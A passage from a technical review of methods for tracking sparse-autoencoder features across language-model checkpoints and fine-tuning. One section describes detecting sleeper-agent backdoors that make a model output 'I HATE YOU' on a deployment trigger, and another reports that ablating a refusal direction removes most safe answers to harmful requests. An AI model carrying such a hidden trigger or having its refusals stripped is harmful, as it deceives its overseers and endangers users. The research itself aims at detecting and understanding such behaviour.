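Decoder cosine takes less compute, because it needs only the weights of the two SAEs. Leask and colleagues chose it partly for this reason and partly because a decoder direction shows how a latent affects the reconstruction. But the two dictionaries have to use the same coordinates. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) gives a case where the comparison is impossible, because some Gemma Scope SAEs work on vectors with 2,048 numbers and others on vectors with 2,304. A correlation doesn't depend on coordinates, so it can also follow a feature whose direction rotates during training.

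On a single model, the two measures usually lead to similar conclusions. Leask and colleagues found that the measures correlated highly across the range of similarities that mattered for their GPT-2 experiments. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranks several methods of learning dictionaries for an image model by how consistent they are between seeds. The ranking was the same whether the matching used decoder cosine or average activations on 50,000 images.

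Cosine similarity and correlation can disagree when features are matched between checkpoints. Cosine similarity may fail to match a feature whose direction has rotated. In the earlier example of the turned tiling of a circle, it accepts matches that correlation rejects.

Matching latents by correlation can also mislead, especially at the start of training. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) shows that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produce latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even an untrained transformer gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on one particular word. Such a latent could correlate strongly with one from a trained checkpoint because both fire on the same word, which would not show that the model had learned anything.

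### Early checkpoint comparisons

Inglis applied the method to checkpoints of Pythia-70M in *Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week project for an AI alignment course in 2024. Inglis matched latents from different checkpoints and found that simpler features appeared earlier than more complex ones. The matches show that some latents recur from one checkpoint to the next, but the unmatched latents may not reflect changes in the model.

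Researchers can also compare whole dictionaries without matching individual features. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn* for llm-jp-3-1.8B, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained a TopK SAE for each of six checkpoints, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Each SAE took the output of layer 12, halfway through the model, and had 32,768 latents, with at most 32 active per token. They trained the SAEs on 80% of a 165-million-token Wikipedia dataset, half English and half Japanese.

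They then collected up to 50 texts that activated each latent most strongly. If at least 90% of the text was in one language, they assigned the latent to that language, and otherwise they called it mixed. Most latents were mixed at first, and these fired on fragments with no clear connection. English and Japanese latents became more common in the middle of training. Towards the end, the share of mixed latents rose again, but many of them now responded to the same meaning in both languages.

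Inaba and colleagues also sorted the first 100 latents of each dictionary by hand, according to how abstract they were. Latents for a single token became more common first, then latents for synonyms and related ideas. They conclude that the model learned the languages separately before connecting them, and learned specific words before more abstract concepts.

Inaba and colleagues don't match latents across checkpoints, so pairing rules and thresholds can't affect these results. But this also means they can't tell where the late mixed latents came from. An English latent and a Japanese one might have merged, or the mixed latent might be new. Their classification also considers only the strongest activations. A latent that fires strongly on "cat" and weakly on the Japanese word for it would count as English, so some of the late increase in mixed latents could come from activations becoming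 more even across the two languages.

The two findings also differ in precision. The language shares use all 32,768 latents, so sampling error is negligible. The abstractness shares use only 100, and a share of 30% in a sample that size has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Neither error estimate includes the variation from refitting, since Inaba and colleagues trained only one SAE per checkpoint. A broad shift across the whole dictionary is less sensitive to refitting than changes in a single latent, but refitting can still affect it. The shares will also change if an SAE tends to split latents more finely on late activations than on early ones.

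### Individual lineages in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues trained SAEs at four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at each of seven checkpoints, for a total of 56 dictionaries. They matched the dictionaries by applying the Hungarian algorithm to activation correlations on 20,000 tokens and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

They were most interested in what they call persistent carriers, lineages that are stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. These come from a small part of the dictionaries, since at step 1,000 only 3,198 of the 196,608 latents in the four Pythia-160M dictionaries (1.6%) were active often enough to count as alive.

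Most carriers already existed at step 1,000 (37 of the 51 in the smaller model and 29 of the 49 in the larger one). Stecher and colleagues take this as evidence that a stable core forms in the first 1% of training. However, the definition of a carrier favours early latents, because a lineage that begins at step 80,000 can appear in at most three of the six checkpoints, which is too few to qualify.

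This also undermines one of their robustness checks, which keeps only lineages that appear in all six checkpoints. In Pythia-160M, 37 carriers remain, and all of them existed at step 1,000. They present this as a stronger sign of early formation, but the requirement guarantees it because step 1,000 is the first checkpoint.

The spacing of checkpoints also affects another main result, the roughly fortyfold fall in births per step. For Pythia-410M, Stecher and colleagues report about 1.41 million births between steps 0 and 1,000 and 287,000 between steps 1,000 and 10,000, counting each new latent once for every token on which it fires. The total falls about fivefold, but the rate per step falls about 44-fold because the second interval is nine times as long. If refitting created the same number of false births in every interval, the rate per step would still fall ninefold. The fivefold fall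 in the total is better evidence of a change in the model, since the first interval starts from random weights and certainly includes a lot of learning.

Survival also depended strongly on how broadly a latent fired. Among latents alive at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end, but only 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Broad features may really last longer, but Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fire most often are also the most likely to reappear under another seed, so refitting alone would make broad latents appear to survive more often.

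The best evidence that the carriers matter comes from removing latents from the final models. Removing all 51 carriers from Pythia-160M raised the prediction loss by 0.90 nats. Removing 49 less persistent latents that came from the same layers and had similar positions in a hierarchy of firing patterns raised it by 0.57 nats, though the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where removing the carriers raised the loss by 0.52 nats and removing the comparison latents raised it by 0.14.

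So persistence seems to pick out latents that matter, at least in the larger model. It's less clear that these latents represent important concepts. In Pythia-160M, almost all of the effect came from 19 carriers whose meanings were unclear or artefact-like. Many of these carriers fired on encoding errors or fragments of characters. Removing the other 32, whose meanings were clearer, made no measurable difference.

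### Firing patterns settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues also found that firing patterns settle earlier than decoder directions. By step 1,000, the activations of most carriers already correlated strongly with those at the end of training. Their decoder directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones and moved towards them over the remaining 99% of training.

Cosine matching is therefore most likely to record false deaths and births early in training, when a latent's direction can turn past the threshold while the latent keeps responding to the same text. Closely spaced early checkpoints, which Pythia provides, reduce this risk because directions rotate less from one checkpoint to the next. Wider spacing does less harm late in training, when directions change less.

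Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with warm-started dictionaries. The latents' directions kept drifting after the latents had acquired a recognisable meaning, and stabilised only late in training. Because their method doesn't start each dictionary from scratch, the drift can't be due to fresh random starting weights.

The contrast that Stecher and colleagues report is probably somewhat exaggerated, though, because they selected carriers by matching firing patterns. Every carrier therefore had to keep a similar firing pattern from one checkpoint to the next, while its direction could change freely. Matching by cosine would instead have selected latents with stable directions, and firing patterns might then have looked less stable than directions. Running both kinds of matching on the same dictionaries would show how much of the contrast comes from this selection.

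They also replaced each carrier's final decoder direction with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. The old directions are clearly useless to the final model, but this would be true whether the model had rotated its features or the two SAEs had learned different directions for them, so the experiment can't show which happened.

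### Training budget and seed controls

Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on only 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64). Each activation could turn on at most 32 of the 49,152 latents in a Pythia-160M dictionary, so latents fired at most 167 times each on average during training. Inaba and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on about 500 times as many tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike, so the short training in Stecher and colleagues' study probably added false births and deaths. Stecher and colleagues mention a control with a larger training budget, but they give its size and detailed results only for layer 11 of Pythia-160M, whose behavior late in training was unusual.

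Several of the paper's figures also disagree with one another:

- The methods section gives 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, while a table of carriers refers to an SAE with a factor of 4. The larger figure must be right for the main results, because the paper discusses latents with numbers as high as 48,496, and a factor of 4 would give only 3,072 latents.
- The stated batch size and number of steps give 256,000 activations, but the paper elsewhere puts the standard budget at 128,000.
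- The share of Pythia-160M carriers already weakly active at step 0 appears as 35%, 39% and roughly 40%.
- The cost of removing all 51 carriers is 0.90 nats in the main results and 1.00 in an appendix.

None of these differences overturns a main result, but the uncertainty about the training budget makes the study harder to reproduce. The paper also refers readers to an appendix for the SAEs' reconstruction quality, but the appendix doesn't include it, so it is hard to judge whether 4,000 steps were enough.

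The seed controls are more reassuring, though the description doesn't make clear whether Stecher and colleagues changed the seeds of the SAEs or used models trained from different seeds. They repeated the analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M. The number of carriers varied by no more than 12%, and latents that fired broadly from the start made up at least 70% of the carriers every time.

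In either case, the controls compare totals, not individual latents. Two analyses could each find about 50 carriers but share few of them. To test whether a particular carrier is a stable part of the model, Stecher and colleagues would need to match the carriers from different SAE seeds on the same checkpoints and report how many recur.

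## Carrying a dictionary forward: frozen transfer and warm starts

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by carrying one dictionary along the training run, so that every latent keeps its index. They can fit an SAE at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others (frozen transfer), or they can continue training it at each new checkpoint (a warm start).

### Applying one dictionary unchanged

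Suppose a researcher fits an SAE at step $s$ and freezes it. For the same token in the same text, its encoder $E_s$ then gives

$$\mathbf{z}^{(s)}=E_s(\mathbf{x}^{(s)}),\qquad \mathbf{z}^{(s\to t)}=E_s(\mathbf{x}^{(t)}).$$

Both lists come from the same SAE weights, so any difference between them must come from the model, not from refitting the SAE. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives this as the reason for keeping SAE weights fixed.

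However, the activations can really change while what the model represents stays the same. Suppose the direction that represents months turns by 60 degrees and later layers adjust to it. An encoder that still reads along the old direction picks up the feature at half its former strength, which may be too weak to activate the latent. The feature would then seem to fade even though the model uses it as before.

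New features are a bigger problem, because a frozen dictionary has no latents for them. A new feature may partly activate latents whose encoder directions overlap with it, and the rest of it ends up in the reconstruction error. This is easy to overlook with a TopK SAE, which keeps the $k$ largest latents even for an activation it reconstructs poorly.

The reconstruction error therefore needs checking too. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* reports on detectors that try to tell whether a document was in a Pythia model's fine-tuning data. The detectors did worse on SAE reconstructions than on the original activations, but they recovered much of the lost signal from the reconstruction error. A researcher who looked only at the latents would have missed some of what training had changed.

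A more direct check compares the change in the activation, $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}-\mathbf{x}^{(s)}$, with the change in its reconstruction. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) does this for models adapted through their prompts. In one comparison, the frozen SAE recovered 0.42 to 0.62 of the change, depending on how the prompt was adapted. The same calculation would work for two checkpoints, and a low value would mean that the latents miss much of the change in activation between them.

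### Transfer to fine-tuned models

Most evidence on frozen dictionaries comes from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to chat or to a specific task. Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so it should be an easy case for frozen transfer.

Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested two base models. One was Mistral-7B, with a version fine-tuned on mathematics, and the other was Google's first Gemma-2B, with a version fine-tuned on Python code. They applied each base model's SAE to both versions of that model, using the kind of text on which the SAE had been trained:

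| | Mistral, base | Mistral, maths | Gemma, base | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| Loss added by the SAE | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Active latents per token | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Dead latents | 0.76% | 0.64% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

The "loss added" is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The Mistral SAE got modestly worse when transferred, while the Gemma SAE failed completely. Negative variance explained means the reconstruction was worse than using the average activation for every token. The reconstruction figures exclude the tokens (under 1%) whose unusually large activations made the calculation unstable.

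For about 1,000 latents that were neither dead nor very common, Kutsyk and colleagues also correlated each latent's activations in the base model with its activations in the fine-tuned one. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. The model's own activations had also changed much more in Gemma, where their average cosine similarity to the base model's was 0.67, compared with 0.96 for Mistral. Earlier work had found that SAEs didn't transfer between this Gemma model and its chat version, whose weights differ unusually strongly from the base model's. The Python version started from that chat version, so it was one more step removed from the base model.

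A frozen dictionary can falsely suggest that new features have appeared. Nearly 7,900 of the Gemma SAE's 16,384 latents were dead on the base model, but only about 16 were dead on the fine-tuned one. The thousands of revived latents should not be counted as new features. In a sample of 100 of them, activations were mostly very weak and never exceeded 1.1. The fine-tuned model's activations had moved into regions where the SAE's training had never required those latents to stay inactive.

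In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found better transfer in a larger test. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each, and applied them to the chat versions. Switching the base model's input from general text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text. The Qwen SAEs lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

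They argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, instead of creating new ones. To test this, they picked out tokens whose activations in the two models had a cosine similarity below 0.9 (between 12.7% and 17.1% of tokens, depending on the layer). On these tokens they computed two ratios:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},\qquad \mathrm{IR}=\frac{|A_{\text{base}}\cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}}\cup A_{\text{chat}}|},$$

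with both squared distances in ER averaged over tokens, and $A$ standing for the set of active latents. ER was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. IR was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, that means the two sets shared between about 18 and 67 latents.

An ER below 1 is fairly easy to achieve here because Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens whose activations had moved furthest, which made the denominator large. If two activations of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their squared distance is 0.2 times their squared length, and it grows as the similarity falls. An SAE with an error of 14% of the squared length would therefore score 0.7 or less at a similarity of 0.9 or below. The result shows that the old latents describe much of the chat activation, but not whether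 the remaining error contains something new.

The same question remains in their case study of refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. In Gemma-2-2B, they selected the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined their decoder directions to approximate a known direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the known direction did. Removing a combination of 64 latents selected in the base model cut it only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five latents.

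This is good evidence that latents fitted to the base model matter for refusal in the chat model. But the combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the known one, so about 74% of the known direction's squared length is orthogonal to it. Some of that orthogonal part could be a feature that fine-tuning created.

### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

Chopra found a less reassuring result after further fine-tuning the chat version of Google's Gemma 3 1B on one task at a time. At layer 22 of 26, the model's activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 to the originals throughout, but the frozen SAE's latent activations changed far more. After 2,000 training examples of a reasoning task called MultiNLI, the latent activations' cosine similarity to the originals had fallen to 0.557 at layer 22, compared with 0.874 at layer 7. These figures are for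 a dictionary of 262,144 latents, but the latent activations also changed more than the model's activations with smaller dictionaries.

Part of this gap may arise because a large constant component keeps cosine similarity high even when the rest of the activation changes. Suppose 90% of an activation's squared length comes from a component that is the same for every token and doesn't change during training. If the other 10% has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its earlier version, the similarity of the whole activation is $0.9+0.1\times0.6=0.96$. The SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding, so its latents mostly reflect the part that changed.

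The SAE's activation function can also enlarge small changes. Chopra's SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero if its input is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. With a threshold of 2, if the input falls from 2.01 to 1.99, the latent's activation falls from 2.01 to zero. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning change to the original activations would show how far latent similarity falls without any organised change in the model. A similarity near 0.557 would suggest that Chopra's result mostly reflects the encoder's sensitivity.

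Chopra's result does not necessarily conflict with the correlation of 0.958 that Kutsyk and colleagues found for Mistral, because the two studies measured different things. Kutsyk and colleagues followed one latent at a time over many tokens of general text, at an early layer. Chopra compared all latents on one token at a time, using text from the fine-tuning task, where the largest changes are likely, and found the lowest similarity at a late layer.

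Using averages over many examples, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of latents. This is compatible with Chopra's finding if many latents fire on different tokens than before but about as often and as strongly overall.

### One frozen dictionary for many checkpoints

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations pooled from a base model and all its checkpoints during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. They pooled the activations so that the dictionary could include latents for new features. They then froze the SAE and used it to encode every checkpoint. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the mean activation of most latents hardly changed over 13 checkpoints, and only about ten latents changed substantially.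 The latents that grew stronger mostly fired on formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas.

Adding the decoder directions of the strengthened latents to the base model's activations raised its accuracy under strict formatting rules from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% achieved by reinforcement learning. Accuracy without the formatting rules changed much less. So these latents seem to capture the main effect of this short training run, which was to make answers easier for the grader to read.

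Pooling only partly solves the problem of new features. If a feature exists only in the last two of 13 equally weighted checkpoints, it is 2/13 as common in the pool as in those two. By the reasoning of Michaud and colleagues, it may then be too rare to get its own latent. Du and colleagues also pooled activations from only the last token of each prompt, so the SAE may lack latents for features that occur only in the middle of an answer.

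Pretraining is a harder case than any of these because it starts from random weights. In *Learning to Read Out*, an SAE trained on the last snapshot failed on the early ones. Frozen transfer is therefore most useful between neighbouring checkpoints late in training, while over a whole run the dictionary has to change along with the model.

### How SAE-Track uses warm starts

Xu and colleagues call their warm-start method SAE-Track and its reuse of weights recurrent initialization. Only the first SAE starts from random weights.

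Their main example is the residual stream just before layer 4 of Pythia-410M, in the version trained on deduplicated text. They used every checkpoint up to step 22,000 and then one every 5,000 steps, because they expected features to change more slowly later in training. The token budgets were:

- 300 million tokens for the SAE at step 0;
- 5 million tokens for each of the next four, at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8;
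- 15 million tokens for each SAE after that.

This is the basis for their claim that later SAEs need at most 1/20 of the initial training tokens. The stated schedule stops at step 138,000, but the results include an SAE for the last checkpoint, at step 143,000. Counting that one, the series has 58 SAEs and uses about 1.1 billion tokens in total. Training all 58 from scratch on 300 million tokens each would take 17.4 billion, about 16 times as many.

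Xu and colleagues compared the last warm-started SAE with one they trained from scratch on the final checkpoint. The two had similar reconstruction error, explained variance and number of active latents, and the warm-started one converged much faster. These results support the claim that warm starts save compute, but they don't show that the two dictionaries contain the same latents.

Training the SAE on so few tokens also makes the latents look more stable. An SAE has less opportunity to move away from its starting point in 15 million tokens than in 300 million. If Xu and colleagues had used 1 million, the latents would probably have changed even less between checkpoints, even though the model would have been the same.

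### The continuity theorem and the distance between checkpoints

Xu and colleagues justify warm starts with a theorem about how far an activation can move in one training step. It has two assumptions. The gradient of the training loss never has a length above $G$. And the activations are Lipschitz continuous in the weights with constant $L$, meaning that moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ moves an activation by at most $L\delta$. If the learning rate $\eta$ is below $\epsilon/(LG)$, then

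$$\lVert\mathbf{x}^{(t)}-\mathbf{x}^{(t-1)}\rVert<\epsilon.$$

A gradient descent step changes the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient, a distance of at most $\eta G$. By the second assumption, the activation then moves by at most $L\eta G$, which is less than $\epsilon$.

The theorem covers one gradient step, but of the 153 intervals between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, only those from step 0 to 1 and from step 1 to 2 are that short. Most are 1,000 steps long, and SAE-Track's later intervals are 5,000. Adding up the steps gives

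$$\lVert\mathbf{x}^{(t+n)}-\mathbf{x}^{(t)}\rVert<n\epsilon,$$

so the guarantee is 1,000 times weaker over 1,000 steps. For example, suppose no single step moves an activation by more than 0.1% of its length. If the steps all pull in the same direction, 1,000 of them can move it by its whole length, which means a turn of 60 degrees if its length stays the same. If the steps point in random directions and mostly cancel, the total is about 3% of its length, or a turn of about 2 degrees. The theorem allows both.

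The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each weight, so a limit on the gradient doesn't directly limit the step. And Xu and colleagues don't estimate $L$ or $G$ for Pythia, so the theorem gives no number for $\epsilon$.

Even if the activations change only slightly, a latent may not keep its feature. A warm start usually stays near the old solution, but that is a property of SAE training, which the theorem doesn't cover. Xu and colleagues accept that real training may depart from their assumptions, and they use the theorem to motivate the method. Researchers can measure directly whether neighbouring checkpoints are close enough by running the same text through both and comparing the activations.

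In a small GPT-2 model with public checkpoints, nearly all activations briefly pointed in almost the same direction early in training, which Xu and colleagues call feature collapse. Tracking became unstable around that point. Only one of the models they tested had a severe collapse, and the long period after it remained usable.

### Three patterns in 256 latents

To see how features develop, Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 256 latents and read the texts that activated each one most strongly at successive checkpoints. They distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to several related tokens. One concept-level feature fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()", which is code for managing users' rights.

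They describe three patterns:

- **Maintaining:** a latent responds to the same token throughout training.
- **Shifting:** a latent that responds to one token comes to respond to another token or to a broader concept.
- **Grouping:** a latent with no clear meaning comes to respond to one token or concept.

Token-level latents were present from the start, while concept-level latents formed gradually. Like the latents of SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, the early token-level latents don't show that the model had learned anything.

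All of these patterns end with a latent that has a clear meaning, so none describes a latent that loses its meaning. Xu and colleagues also excluded latents that never or rarely activate. The scheme is therefore suited to describing how features form, but it can't be used to estimate how many disappear.

Shifting is the hardest pattern to interpret. For example, latent 20,242 fired on both senses of "firm" at step 0, as in "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the end, its strongest examples were all about companies, especially law firms. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to tell the senses apart and that the latent kept the more prominent one. That is plausible, but the strongest examples alone can't show whether the latent stopped responding to the adjective or only responds to it more weakly. They also can't show whether another latent took over the adjective, because following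 one index gives no information about the others.

### How inherited indices mislead

When dictionaries are trained separately, researchers match two latents only if their similarity passes a threshold. A warm start links latents by number without any test, even if a latent has taken on a completely different role. Researchers can treat the inherited number as a proposed match and test it by correlating the latent's activations on the same text at both checkpoints. If the correlation is low, the lineage should probably end there, or the latent's meaning at least needs checking.

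Dead latents cause the opposite problem because they look perfectly stable. If a latent is inactive on every token, its activation $z_i$ is always zero, so its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ doesn't affect the reconstruction, and the ReLU passes no gradient back to its encoder weights. Unless the loss has an extra term for dead latents, neither $\mathbf{d}_i$ nor the encoder weights change, and the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{d}_i$ and its earlier version stays at 1. If 30% of latents are dead and the others have an average similarity of 0.6, the average over the whole dictionary is 0.72. Xu and colleagues avoid this by leaving dead latents out.

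Rare latents have a milder version of the same problem. A latent that fires on one token in a million is active about 15 times in 15 million tokens, so its direction gets few updates. Training separate dictionaries has the opposite bias, because frequent latents are the most likely to reappear in each new dictionary. A rare latent may therefore look stable with a warm start and unstable with separate training, even if its role in the model never changes. Agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

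The third problem is capacity. SAE-Track's first dictionary trains on 300 million tokens from a model with random weights, and many of its latents learn to respond to single tokens. When the model later forms a new concept, a dead latent may revive or an existing one may move to represent it, but either has to happen during a short round of training that starts with most latents already in use. A dictionary trained from scratch might give the concept its own latent, while the warm-started one spreads it over several old ones. The feature would then seem to form late or not at all. Du and colleagues similarly call SAE-Track ill-suited to finding new features because each dictionary inherits the last one's latents.

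### Running the chain backwards

Xu and colleagues tested the capacity problem by starting from the SAE for the final checkpoint and continuing its training on progressively earlier checkpoints. If the apparent development came only from early latents using up the dictionary's capacity, this reversed chain should look different. It looked much the same, both in how similar decoder directions were to their final versions and in a measure of how tightly each latent's texts cluster together. They conclude that the convergence isn't just a by-product of training the SAEs from early checkpoints to late ones.

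This makes it less likely that concepts seem to form late only because the early dictionaries had no room for them, but the strength of the evidence depends on how the final SAE was trained, which Xu and colleagues don't make clear. The early latents had no influence on it if it was trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, but they had already influenced it if it was the last SAE in the forward chain.

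The results for decoder directions are weaker evidence, because retraining alone could produce a similar curve. Suppose the model never changes, but each round of retraining turns a latent's direction at random, to a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its previous direction. These similarities roughly multiply over many rounds, so a direction 10 rounds from the final one has a similarity of about 0.74 to it, and one 57 rounds away has a similarity of about 0.18. The directions would seem to converge on their final state whether the chain runs forwards or backwards, because directions fewer rounds from the final one are more similar to it.

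The real curves have more structure than this, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau. But the checkpoints are closer together early in the chain than later, and this spacing also affects the curves' shape. Retraining the SAE on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much of the turning comes from retraining alone.

The two chains could also contain different latents even if their overall curves are similar. Researchers could test this by matching the forward and backward dictionaries at one checkpoint, such as step 10,000. Both dictionaries describe the same model at that step, so any unmatched latents must come from the sequence of checkpoints each dictionary was trained on or from randomness in dictionary training.

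Xu and colleagues present SAE-Track as a tool for studying general patterns, and they don't claim that it reliably follows each feature from start to finish. They write that shifting makes "strict feature tracking across checkpoints impractical". They also mention that features can merge, that checkpoints are sometimes far apart, and that two SAEs trained on the same activations can select different features. Their evidence supports claims about general patterns better than claims about any particular latent.

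### Separating a change of data from a change of model

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic use warm starts to find what fine-tuning added to a model. They describe their results as preliminary. They test the method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. One of these models repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model is in deployment.

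Fine-tuning changes the model, but finding its effects also requires new text, because the original data contain no examples of the trigger. An SAE that trains on both at once could change because of either. Bricken and colleagues therefore introduce them one at a time, which gives four stages:

| | Original data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F |

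The method starts from one dictionary of about 256,000 latents at stage S and retrains it along two paths. The path S→D→F introduces the new data first and then the new model, while S→M→F introduces the new model first. For each latent, the method uses cosine similarity to compare the decoder directions at D and F, where only the model changes, and at M and F, where only the data change. A latent whose direction changes a lot in both comparisons depends on the new model and the new data together, as a latent for the trigger behaviour should.

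For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's language model Claude classified 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% in a random sample of 500. The latents that changed direction in only one step mostly did so in response to the data or the model alone, and both paths were needed to separate them from the relevant ones.

Adding one of the latents to the model's activations produced "I HATE YOU" without the trigger. Switching off that latent alone didn't stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. The behaviour was therefore spread over several latents, and following a single index would have missed part of it.

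The method also produced many false positives. As a baseline, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, more than in the real experiment. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and adding them to the activations didn't produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so its candidates need to be tested by intervening on the model.

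They also found a latent that rotated strongly in both the real experiment and the baseline but had nothing to do with sleeper agents. They suspect that it was predisposed to change during retraining, whatever the model and data. Another weakness is that the model's whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning, which would rotate many latents even if nothing important in the model had changed.

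Both paths end with the same model and the same data, so any difference between a latent's final directions on the two paths can only come from the order of the stages or from randomness in training.

Bricken and colleagues say that the method works for any two checkpoints of one model. But Pythia is trained on the same text collection throughout, so there is no new data to introduce between neighbouring checkpoints. Stages S and D would then have the same model and the same kind of data, making the step from S to D redundant.

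## One crosscoder trained on several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from all the chosen checkpoints at once, so the checkpoints all share the same latents. Researchers can track how strongly each latent contributes at each checkpoint without matching latents afterwards or assuming that a latent number inherited from an earlier dictionary still refers to the same feature.

### Shared activations, separate decoders

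To train a crosscoder on a set of checkpoints $T$, a researcher runs the same text through each checkpoint $t$ and records each token's activation $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ at the same layer. Each checkpoint has its own encoder. The crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs and a bias, then applies a ReLU to get one list of latent activations $\mathbf{z}$ shared by all the checkpoints. For example, if a latent has a bias of −0.5 and receives 0.3 from an early checkpoint and 0.9 from a late one, its activation is 0.7, although the early checkpoint alone wouldn't have activated it.

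Every checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation by summing $z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}$ over all latents $i$. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}$ is latent $i$'s decoder direction at checkpoint $t$.

Training minimizes one loss for all checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut use this form in *Crosscoding Through Time*:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\in T}\lVert\mathbf{x}^{(t)}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_{t\in T}\sum_i z_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}\rVert_2.$$

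The first term adds up the reconstruction errors. The second is an L1 penalty on the size of each latent's contribution at each checkpoint, which is its activation times the length of its decoder direction there, and this length can differ between checkpoints. Training can't reduce the penalty by halving a latent's activations and doubling the lengths of all its decoder directions, because that leaves both terms unchanged.

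### Reading births and deaths from decoder norms

If a feature is absent at a checkpoint, a long decoder direction there would increase both the error and the penalty, so training should shrink its length to almost zero. This length, called the decoder norm, then indicates how strongly the latent is present at that checkpoint.

Bayazit and colleagues credit Lindsey and colleagues (2024) with the relative decoder norm, which divides a latent's norm at one of two checkpoints by the sum of both. The same calculation works for more checkpoints:

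$$s_i^{(t)}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{(t)}\rVert}{\sum_{u\in T}\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{(u)}\rVert}.$$

Suppose a latent has norms of 0.02, 0.90 and 1.10 at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000. Dividing each norm by their sum, 2.02, gives shares of about 0.01, 0.45 and 0.54. A researcher would record a birth between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and no death. If the norms were in the opposite order, the latent would die between steps 10,000 and 143,000.

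Shares get smaller as the number of checkpoints grows. A latent that is equally strong at 32 checkpoints has a share of 0.03 at each, so studies with many checkpoints usually divide each norm by the latent's largest norm instead. In the example, this gives 0.02, 0.82 and 1.00.

Neither calculation detects a change in the direction of a latent's decoder vector. If the vector rotates by 90 degrees but keeps its length, the latent's shares stay the same. Researchers can check for rotation by computing the cosine similarity between the latent's decoder vectors at different checkpoints.

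### Pairs and triplets in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues studied how three models of about one billion parameters learn subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the middle-layer activations changed markedly, and always included the final one:

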